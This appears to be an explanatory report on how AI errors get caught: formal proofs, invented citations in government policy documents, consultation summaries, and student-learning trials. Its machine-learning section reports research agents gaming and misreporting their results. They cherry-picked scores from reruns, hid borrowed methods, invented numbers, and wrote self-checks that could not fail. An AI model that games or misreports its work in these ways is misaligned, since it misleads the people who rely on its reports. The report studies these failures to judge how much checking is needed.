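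Readers can also assume that the code proves more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture. A reader who assumes it does makes the same mistake as one who trusts a citation because the cited study exists. Three of the papers without code have been retracted over a mistaken sign.

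The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, and experts had already vetted it. By contrast, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced it had proved the classification in Lean in October. When Xena's post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully.

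People also have to decide which axioms (statements accepted without proof) to assume. Lean can print the axioms that any theorem depends on. Lecture notes from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, list Lean's three standard axioms. The first lets a proof choose an element from any collection that is not empty, the second treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as one. Rubinstein confirmed that the Riemann proof uses only these three.

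Mathematicians also knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could fully explain why. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, is still a draft and relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

### Two models try to match a human invention

Machine-learning research has no equivalent of the kernel. A paper may claim that a new training method works better than an old one, and a reader who doubts it has to examine the code and experiment records or rerun the experiments.

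*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train models. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

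Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. The figure was 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains outside the task. Fable's method produced no real improvement.

Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If a new method is on average no better than the old one, but its score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average beat the old method by about 1.5 points. In its notes, Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

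The write-ups also described their methods at length without saying that the methods had little effect or came largely from existing work. Owen and Bye say the accounts "weren't directly untrue", but they misled by omission.

The training data of two newer models probably included descriptions of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched the code it was given for "SDPO", but its write-up did not mention the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up. The change it presented as its main novelty contributed little. The test used only one human invention, so it is better evidence about these write-ups than about how often models can innovate.

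### Accurate results, unsupported conclusions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

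The agent did all the engineering. It repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Even so, the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

In one paper, the agent looked for a way to detect when the data given to a tabular model had changed in character. It tried a few signals from inside the model, and when they failed it concluded that no internal signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy. The other paper was about the personalities that language models adopt. Its reviewer, David Africa, objected that the agent seemed to have picked the main traits by hand and that one of its measures might be circular.

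Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its papers more convincing. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. The agent reported its results honestly, but they did not support its conclusions. In a formal proof, the kernel would have rejected Nguyen's "huge leap" from a few cases to all of them.

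The agent also made poor use of good advice. An AI reviewer told it that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing would work. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Africa found the resulting paper so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems.

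### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Misreporting was much more common in a larger test. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that the original scientists had suggested. An AI judge compared each of the 135 new papers with the agent's code and records. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. A paper could fail in several ways:

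| Problem | Papers affected (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| Test data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the method being compared | 15 |
| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

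GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed, including Claude Opus 4.8, which Kirgis and colleagues had found honest. Different standards probably explain much of the difference, since a single mismatch was enough to fail the integrity check, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to deceive.

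The agents' checks on their own work were often too lenient. Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that it had run every planned experiment, and the program reported 41 out of 41. But the agent had built the program from the same incomplete list it had used to launch the experiments, so the program could not detect that four were missing. Lee and colleagues found lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 runs they examined by hand.

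GPT-6 Astra judged the papers in this test and was also the best-scoring agent. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a different company's model judge 30 of the papers again. That model ranked the groups of agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the figure of 114 depends partly on the judge.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. For example, a paper might present the result of its best run as the average of five. Checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the files would miss 87–95% of these errors.

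One program also checks whether the text around a number points to the right source. It confirmed 85 numbers, about a quarter of those it examined, and people agreed that 78 of the 85 were traceable. Most of the numbers it could not confirm were traceable too, so a failure to confirm is not evidence of an error. Even when a number is confirmed, this shows only that the agent recorded that result, and the experiment behind it may still be badly designed.

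Earlier systems had similar problems. Lee and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, a 2025 test in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results on about 80% of tasks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation that found invented numbers in papers by the AI Scientist, an automated research system.

### When a check is worth its cost

Owen and Bye argue that misleading write-ups undercut the value of AI research, because a person has to check all of it. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its cost, the chance of an error and the loss if the error goes unnoticed. If a check catches every error, it pays when

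cost of the check < chance of an error × loss from an error

Suppose that an error costs the user 100 minutes and a check takes 3. The break-even error rate is then 3%.

| Error rate | Expected loss without a check | Cost of a check | Better choice | Errors missed per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | Check | 0 |
| 1% | 1 minute | 3 minutes | Don't check | 10 |

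A better model can therefore lead users to miss more errors. Suppose a user checks every answer and catches every error when the error rate is 5%, but sensibly stops checking when it falls to 1%. The number of missed errors per 1,000 answers then rises from none to ten.

This may be an efficient choice. The user avoids spending 3,000 minutes to prevent errors that would waste 1,000, so the average time lost per answer falls from 3 minutes to 1. The argument is sound for someone who uses a model privately and bears all the consequences.

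It fails when other people bear part of the loss. If each error also wastes 400 minutes of later readers' time, the total loss is 500 minutes and a check is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.6%. But an author who counts only their own 100 minutes will not check until the rate exceeds 3%. At a rate of 1%, skipping the check saves the author 3 minutes per answer, while errors waste an average of 1 minute of the author's time and 4 minutes of readers' time. Penalties such as arXiv's suspensions can narrow this gap by increasing the author's own loss from errors.

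To choose efficiently, the user also has to know the error rate, and a user who stops checking no longer learns what it is. If an update raised the rate from 1% back to 5%, checking would be worthwhile again, but the user might not realise, especially since readers often miss errors they are not looking for. Checking a random one in twenty answers would take an average of only 9 seconds per answer. After 1,000 answers, the user would have made 50 checks. The chance that those checks find no errors is 61% if the error rate is 1%, but only 8% if it is 5%.

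Quicker checks help more directly. At an error rate of 1%, a half-minute check is worthwhile even for a user who thinks only of their own time. Checking with Lean takes little human time, although it can need a lot of computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

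In machine learning, Kirgis and colleagues needed days of expert time to review each paper. Lee and colleagues' AI judge took about 28 minutes per paper on average, while an agent took more than 14 hours to produce one. However, the judge's verdicts are much less certain than a kernel's.

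## Invented sources in government documents: a US grant policy and South Africa's draft AI policy

Government documents often have opponents with a reason to look up every reference, which few readers of a research paper have. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Within about three weeks, lawyers for organisations that had lost their grants had looked for the seven articles HHS cited and failed to find five of them as cited.

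### The new conditions

Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026. By law, three quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that "rigorous evaluation" has proved effective, and the rest to developing and testing new ones. Congress gave a separate $35 million to programmes that teach only abstinence.

On 23 June HHS published two notices, one for each kind of grant, inviting applications for about $72 million in total. Every recipient would have to teach "sexual risk avoidance", which in practice means abstinence, and promote "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how a healthy body works. HHS ruled out material that it thought would "normalize" sexual activity among minors. At the end of June it cancelled 53 of the programme's 67 existing grants, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed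 HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026).

Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State and two non-profit organisations sued. They asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to suspend the new conditions and the cancellations until it decided the case.

### Seven articles

HHS wrote in the notices that girls who learn body literacy "are much more likely to remain abstinent compared to their body-illiterate peers". The plaintiffs quoted this in their *Complaint* (2026) and objected that some of the articles cited for it and related claims did not seem to exist. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, told the court in a declaration that two of the seven articles appeared to be entirely made up. Three others, she said, were not in the journals named, although their titles resembled those of articles in different journals.

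In their brief, *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that the real articles would not have helped HHS. HHS cited one on "adolescent sexual decision-making", but the likely original analysed rates of sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. It cited another for the claim about abstinence, but the likely original reviewed the effectiveness of family planning methods based on fertility awareness.

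If HHS had corrected only the journal names, it would have had five real references, at least two of which did not support the text. An automated title search would have caught the two invented articles and perhaps the three wrong journals, but somebody had to read the real articles to discover that some were about something else.

Judge Christopher Cooper addressed the point in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), published on 19 August. He wrote that the studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Cooper quoted the counts in the opinion from Talmor's declaration, so they come from one side's lawyer and not from a separate check by the court.

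It is plausible that HHS used AI, particularly because two of the articles do not exist, and it is hard to invent an article by accident. The other three are weaker evidence, because people also copy the wrong title or journal. Nobody has published drafts or records showing how HHS wrote the notices. Whether HHS used AI hardly matters to the legal question, because the court had to decide whether HHS had good reasons for its policy.

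Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) says HHS offered "no defense" of the sources. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), HHS argued mainly that the dispute over cancelled grants belonged in another court and that the notices were only invitations to apply. HHS also did not answer a request for comment from *The Washington Post*, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026).

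Looking up seven titles takes perhaps 35 minutes, at five minutes each, which is little time for a department offering $72 million. But a bad reference would do HHS little harm unless somebody else noticed it, whereas the plaintiffs could use each one as evidence in court.

### One sentence in 61 pages

US law requires government agencies to give reasonable explanations for their decisions. A court can block a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The court may not replace the agency's policy with one it likes better.

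Cooper found the new policy likely to be arbitrary on three grounds:

- Its terms were too vague for grant recipients to know how to comply.
- It ran against the evidence, overlooked important problems or pursued aims that Congress had not intended.
- HHS had departed from its earlier policy without properly acknowledging or explaining the change.

The discussion of these grounds runs to about eleven pages, but the cited studies take up only one sentence, on page 46, with a supporting quotation from Talmor. That sentence is part of the second ground and is one of several reasons given there for doubting the body-literacy requirement. HHS itself had described a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and according to evidence HHS did not dispute, no existing body-literacy programme met the new conditions. A programme that does not exist cannot have a record of success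 to repeat, so the requirement would have conflicted with the law on the larger group of grants even if all seven articles had been genuine.

The second ground also covered requirements unrelated to the seven articles. For instance, Cooper doubted that anyone could run an effective pregnancy prevention programme without discussing sex. The result would therefore almost certainly have been the same without the sentence about the studies.

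An earlier version of the policy supports this reading. HHS tried to impose several of the same conditions in July 2025, but another judge struck them down that October because they were vague and HHS had not justified them. HHS had therefore decided on much of the policy about a year before it published the notices with the seven citations. The requirement that every recipient teach body literacy was new.

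Still, a false source can do more damage in a document like this than in an ordinary research paper. A researcher can often replace a bad reference with a good one, but an American court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. At the hearing, HHS's lawyers said that not all teaching had to cover abstinence or body literacy, but Cooper would not let this milder version replace the written requirement. By the same rule, HHS presumably could not have saved the requirement by finding better studies after the case began. It would have had to make the decision again using the new evidence.

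Cooper's conclusions are provisional because the court had not yet seen the full record of how HHS made the decision, and most of the evidence about what works came from the plaintiffs. Cooper noted, for example, that the evidence did not show whether abstinence-only teaching fails for every age group or community.

### What the ruling changed

In *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) barred HHS from applying the new policy until a final ruling. But the court did not restore the cancelled grants, because its power to do so was unclear.

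The cancelled grants stayed cancelled, and HHS's sources were a minor part of the judge's reasoning. But HealthDay reported in its headline that the grants had been "spared for now" after the judge found that HHS had used fake sources. The article also attributed Talmor's count to the judge.

In late September, with less than a week of the financial year left, HHS had spent only about $500,000 of the programme's $101 million, according to a letter from 92 members of Congress described in NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026). In October Hennepin County alleged that the administration had illegally awarded programme funds to an ill-equipped contractor linked to President Trump. The county's lawyers said the administration had acted with unusual haste and out of public view, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally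 awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*.

Most of the losses fell on the people running the programmes. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, one of the plaintiffs, had laid off ten staff by 20 July. Hennepin County had asked for $1.97 million for the coming year, nearly 94% of its programme's budget. HHS justified the cancellations by objecting to particular teaching materials and pointing to its new priorities. It could have done both without citing any research, so it would be wrong to blame the invented articles for these losses.

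### A draft withdrawn after sixteen days

Invented sources had a more direct effect in South Africa. The cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, which the government published on 10 April 2026. Journalists then found fictitious sources in it, and the minister responsible withdrew it on 26 April.

South Africa's Cabinet evidently approved the draft AI policy without catching its invented sources. This is not very surprising, since ministers meet to decide whether to support a policy and may reasonably assume that the department has checked the references. Peer reviewers often make the same assumption about authors.

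The false references did less harm than they would have in a finished policy, because a draft does not yet bind anybody. They mainly caused delay, redrafting, and a loss of trust in a government that was proposing how the country should manage AI. Withdrawing the draft also had an advantage over quickly replacing the references, which can leave every sentence they supported unchanged. Redrafting gives a department the chance to check whether those sentences were right, though it may not do so.

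### Two reports that kept their conclusions

A year earlier, in May 2025, the White House had published the "MAHA" ("Make America Healthy Again") report on children's health, produced by a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The news site NOTUS reported a week later that seven of the cited studies did not exist. *The Washington Post* counted 522 footnotes in the first version, at least 21 of which had dead links, according to HealthDay. Dead links are weak evidence of invention, because real pages move or disappear, but the missing studies are harder to explain. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government corrected the references while maintaining that the report's substance had not changed.

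A similar case occurred in Australia. In July 2025 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the system that penalises unemployed people who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor there with a book that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government later got some of its money back.

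Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations stood. Rudge told *The Guardian* that in places Deloitte had replaced one invented reference with several new ones. This suggested to Rudge that the original claims had not rested on any particular evidence.

The invented quotation is more worrying than the invented book because a department that wants to know whether its penalties are lawful may treat a report's account of a judgment as advice and act on it.

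### Do invented sources make policy worse?

| Document | Who found the errors | How soon | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US grant notices | Lawyers suing HHS | About three weeks | A judge blocked the policy, mainly for other reasons |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Journalists | Within 16 days | The minister withdrew the draft |
| MAHA report | Journalists | One week | The government corrected the references and kept the findings |
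| Deloitte report | An academic | The next month | Deloitte corrected the report and repaid part of its fee |

Outsiders found the errors in all four cases. This may reflect how such cases become public as much as how carefully governments check, since a department that catches a false reference before publication has no reason to announce it. The cases therefore cannot show how common invented sources are in government documents.

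These cases also offer little evidence that invented sources change which policies governments choose. HHS had wanted much of its policy before it cited the seven articles. The MAHA commission and Deloitte kept their main conclusions after the sources were removed, either because the conclusions had other support or because they were unwilling to reconsider them. Either way, the false references do not seem to have been the reason for the decisions.

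Officials have always been able to look for evidence after making up their minds, but they used to learn something about the policy when they found none. An official might have spent an afternoon looking in vain for studies showing that body literacy leads to abstinence. A model can supply seven plausible references in a few seconds even if no such research exists, so the official never finds out that the search should have failed. Invented sources could therefore make policy worse without persuading anybody. None of the four cases shows that this happened, because that would require knowing what the drafters would have done if they had been told accurately what evidence existed.

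The two articles that HHS seems to have misdescribed were harder for outsiders to catch than the invented ones, but HHS did list their authors and titles. When officials use a model to summarise evidence or letters from the public for a minister, there may be no reference list to check.

### Summaries of what the public said

In early 2024 Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, tested Llama 2 70B by having it summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The model had to pick out recommendations, calls for more regulation, and references to the regulator. Staff did the same task, and assessors scored the summaries without being told that a model had written some of them. The human summaries earned 81% of the available points, and the model's earned 47%.

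The assessors found that the model missed nuance and context, left out relevant points and sometimes stressed minor ones. Some thought that using it would create extra work, because they would have to check its output against the submissions. The trial covered only five documents, and better models already existed at the time. Current models would probably be much better at finding the relevant passages. It is less clear that they would keep every qualification, given how often newer models widened the conclusions of medical studies.

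A later British trial had better results on a narrower task. In 2025 the government's AI team tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool suggested themes, officials revised them, and the tool then sorted the responses by theme. Its F1 score, measured against human experts' choices, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of the tool's choices that were right with the share of the right choices it found.

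If the experts put 100 responses under a theme and the tool also puts 100 there, a score of 0.76 means that 76 responses are in both groups. The tool has missed 24 of the experts' choices and added 24 others. The total is still right, so a minister who wants to know which concerns were most common may get a good answer even if the tool misplaces many responses. Experts also disagree with each other about where a response belongs, so some of these differences may not be mistakes.

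However, a minister cannot learn what people meant from a count of themes. Suppose that 2,000 people respond to a plan to license cosmetic clinics. Of the 1,200 who support it, 500 do so only if inspectors visit every clinic. A summary that reports 60% support is accurate, but only 35% of respondents support the plan without that condition. Leaving out the condition is the same kind of error as dropping "may" from the conclusion of a medical study, and it could make an unpopular version of the plan look popular.

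Neither trial followed the summaries through to a decision, so the trials do not show whether such errors have changed a policy. They would be hard for an outsider to find, because reading all 2,000 responses at five minutes each would take 167 hours. Checking HHS's seven references at the same rate would take 35 minutes. Outsiders can read the responses only if the government publishes them.

Officials could read a random sample of 100 responses in a little over eight hours. In the example, about 25 of these would contain the condition about inspections, so the omission would be obvious. Sampling is much less likely to reveal the omission of rare but important information. If a single hospital had warned of infections from one product, its letter would have only a 5% chance of being in the sample.

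## Learning from an assistant that makes mistakes: experiments with students

A lawyer who doubts a reference in a government notice knows how to look it up, but a student who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject often can't spot an error without already having the knowledge they are trying to gain.

An assistant can harm learning by leading students to believe its errors or by doing work they needed to practice. The second harm can occur even if every answer is right. The best-known experiment mainly provides evidence about lost practice. Evidence about false beliefs comes from smaller studies in which researchers deliberately planted errors.

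### Practice with a chatbot, then an exam without one

In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school took part in an experiment during their mathematics lessons. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

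The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in the practice period:

- Students without AI had their textbooks and notes.
- Students with the plain chatbot could also ask GPT-4, which had the text of the problem and an instruction to help.
- Students with the tutor used the same model, but teachers had supplied the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, and the instructions were to give hints and never the full answer.

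One problem asked for the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. If a student asked for the answer, the plain chatbot would typically give a full solution, while the tutor would ask what the student had tried so far.

The table gives average marks out of 100. For the two AI groups, each figure is the average without AI plus the tool's estimated effect, adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences.

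| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor with hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, but they scored 17% lower in the exam. The tutor more than doubled practice marks but made no detectable difference to exam marks.

The 17% loss equals 5.4 marks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10. The researchers' preregistered comparison, which made no adjustments, gave a loss of 3.5 marks, or about 11%. The harm was real but its size is uncertain, and these are early results from one school, with a model that is now very old.

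The students did not notice this. In a survey after each exam, students who had used the plain chatbot rated their learning and performance no lower than students without AI rated theirs. Students who had used the tutor thought they had done better in the exam, although they hadn't.

### Did the chatbot's errors mislead the students?

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers tested the plain chatbot by sending it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It gave the right answer only 51% of the time. In 42% of cases it used a wrong method, and in 8% it used a correct method but miscalculated.

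These errors clearly affected practice marks. The researchers estimated that students with the chatbot scored about 36 marks higher than students without AI on a problem the chatbot always got right, and about 9 marks lower on one where it always used a wrong method. Miscalculations hurt marks about as much as wrong methods did, even though high-school students should find them easier to spot. The most likely explanation is that many students copied the answer without following the working. In the first session, about two thirds of students' opening messages either pasted in the question or asked for the answer. Practice marks counted towards final grades, so students had a reason to copy.

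Bastani and colleagues found no significant evidence that students had learned wrong methods from the chatbot. Students who had would be expected to repeat those methods on the matching exam problems, but marks were not significantly lower on problems where the chatbot had tended to use a wrong method during practice. The researchers conclude that students lost marks mainly because they had used the chatbot as a "crutch" instead of doing the thinking themselves.

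The data fit this conclusion but do not rule out false beliefs as a cause. Together, the estimates imply that about 3.5 marks of the exam loss would remain if the chatbot had made no errors, and that its errors account for the other 2. None of the estimates behind this split is statistically significant. The confidence interval for the effect of wrong methods is so wide that they could explain most of the loss or none of it. Comparing the chatbot with the tutor does not settle the question either, because the tutor differed in two ways at once, having the right solutions and withholding them from students.

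If the split is roughly right, a more accurate model would remove only the smaller part of the harm. Today's leading models rarely make mistakes on problems like these, so a student who copies from one would get higher practice marks than the Turkish students did and would have even less reason, before the exam, to suspect that anything was wrong.

### Tutors with planted errors

To find out whether learners catch errors, researchers have to know where the errors are. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual mistakes about the subject. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could consult an online textbook and search engines. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reporting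 them.

Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants whose chatbot made errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't help someone who knows nothing about the subject or is wrong about it. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. Participants who trusted it less reported its errors more often.

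The large gap in practice marks reflects both false beliefs and copying. Someone who copies a chatbot's wrong answer may forget it by the next day. Li and colleagues conclude that undetected errors harmed learning and lowered participants' confidence in their own ability. But they did not assign people to groups entirely at random (a quasi-experimental design), so existing differences between the groups could explain some of the difference in results.

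In a randomised experiment, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (*When LLMs Hallucinate*, 2025) gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems. One group received no feedback. The others received feedback written by a model, which contained errors in none, half or all of the cases. Surprisingly, learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more between the first test and the last than learners with no feedback.

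These learners also spent more time on the problems and were more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that the learners noticed the mistakes and that this made them think harder. A wrong explanation can also contain useful parts. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues found in *Math Education with Large Language Models* that explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers still taught people more than seeing only the correct answer, though less than correct explanations did.

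The results conflict less than they seem to. Feedback that is wrong every time gives the learner many chances to notice, while most real assistants are right often enough to seem trustworthy. Of the three feedback groups in Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, only the one with errors in half of its feedback did not improve significantly. That does not prove that occasional errors are worse than constant ones, because the difference in significance between groups may be due to chance. But students face occasional errors in practice, and a subtle statistical mistake in an otherwise sound lesson is closer to that than feedback that is always wrong.

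### Whether prior knowledge protects learners

People who know a subject are consistently better at recognising errors in it. Steinbach and colleagues found that learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate. *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong* describes an experiment in which 77 primary-school pupils worked with a robot that used ChatGPT. Most could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and those who could do the mathematics themselves were better at telling them apart. This is encouraging for primary-school sums, but the same children might not be able to check an explanation of something they had not yet studied.

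It is less clear that prior knowledge protects test scores. Li and colleagues found that errors lowered practice marks most among people who knew little about statistics. In Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, prior knowledge did not significantly affect how much learners gained.

Factors other than prior knowledge also mattered in the statistics study. Participants who had used chatbots less, or whose first language was not English, reported fewer errors. Women's practice marks fell further than men's when the chatbot was wrong.

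Tiffany Li suggests withholding such chatbots while students are first learning a concept and introducing them later, for example when a class is revising for a test. This would reduce the risk of false beliefs, but students would lose the explanations of new material that many of them want most. It would not prevent copying either, since the Turkish students copied even though they had already covered their topics in class and their teachers had just reviewed them.

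### Telling students that the tutor can be wrong

Many assistants carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested such a notice on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were learning to solve pairs of equations with hints from a cartoon fox. Some students read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance, while the rest read only that they should pay attention to its messages.

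The students who saw the warning asked the fox for more hints, 1.09 per step of a problem compared with 0.75 for the other students. Both groups made about as many errors and took about as long. Nagashima and colleagues think the warning may have made students reflect more on the advice or on their own uncertainty, but they acknowledge that the extra hints may not have led to any learning. Cancelled classes kept many students from taking the final test. The fox's hints also contained no errors, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning helps students catch them.

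Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every answer doesn't help learners tell which ones are wrong, so they can only discount all of them, including those that would have taught them something. Shorter answers helped learners find faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more.

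Students can learn from an AI that they know makes mistakes. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which students discussed common misconceptions about physics with an AI "peer", knowing that it could get up to 40% of questions wrong. Afterwards they scored 10.5 percentage points higher than a control group that had discussed the history of physics. Because the two groups discussed different topics, the trial doesn't show whether the warning made the AI safer to learn from.

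### Trials since the Turkish experiment

Many newer trials test whether students learn more with AI than without it. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched a collection of 1,686 papers on AI and education. They found 52 that could credibly test cause and effect, 42 of them on tools for students. Most of the newer ones studied people at college or university. During screening, a language model rejected 104 experimental papers before any researcher read them. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that it may have excluded some good ones.

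They conclude that AI seems more useful when students use it to understand material than when they have it produce work for them, and that neither use consistently improves learning. These are five of the trials they describe:

| Students | Use of AI | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| 1,423 in grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | Pairs used Google's Gemini in lessons, with goals set by teachers | 0.26 standard deviations higher than with ordinary lessons |
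| 211 undergraduates, US | Studying an unfamiliar technical topic and writing an essay | Higher than with traditional resources, at once and a week later |
| 6,997 in grades 6–8, US | Hints and explanations on a mathematics practice platform | No overall difference on a later test |
| 344 aged 14–15, England | Studying two passages with a chatbot | Lower than with note-taking |
| 85 undergraduates, Brazil | Preparing a presentation with ChatGPT | Lower on a surprise test 45 days later |

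A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. That is a substantial improvement for eight weeks, but Google helped run the trial of its own product, and students who were already good at mathematics gained most. Like the Turkish students, those in the English trial misjudged how much the chatbot helped them. They preferred it and found it more helpful than taking notes, even though they learned least with it.

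The Brazilian students who used ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on their presentation, while the others spent 5.8. Their lower scores may therefore partly reflect less time spent on the subject. Letting the assistant do the work still harmed their learning, but students who used the saved hours to study might avoid this.

Evidence on whether a tutor should withhold answers, as the Turkish one did, has also become more mixed. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately received the right answer with an explanation later scored higher than those who first received encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of guidance may matter more than whether a tool withholds the answer. In Turkey, teachers had written notes on each problem, while in the American trial the model generated the hints.

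Outside experiments, students choose how to use AI. One study in the review analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a platform for practising mathematics. Its text problems are easy to paste into a chatbot, while problems with graphs are harder to copy. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, the odds of a right answer fell by about 25% for text problems relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have got 80% right, that means a fall to 75%. The researchers could not see who had used a chatbot, and something else may have affected results on the two kinds of problem differently, but the pattern is what one would expect from copying. Rismanchian, one of the researchers, told FutureEd, an American education think tank, that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and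 science.

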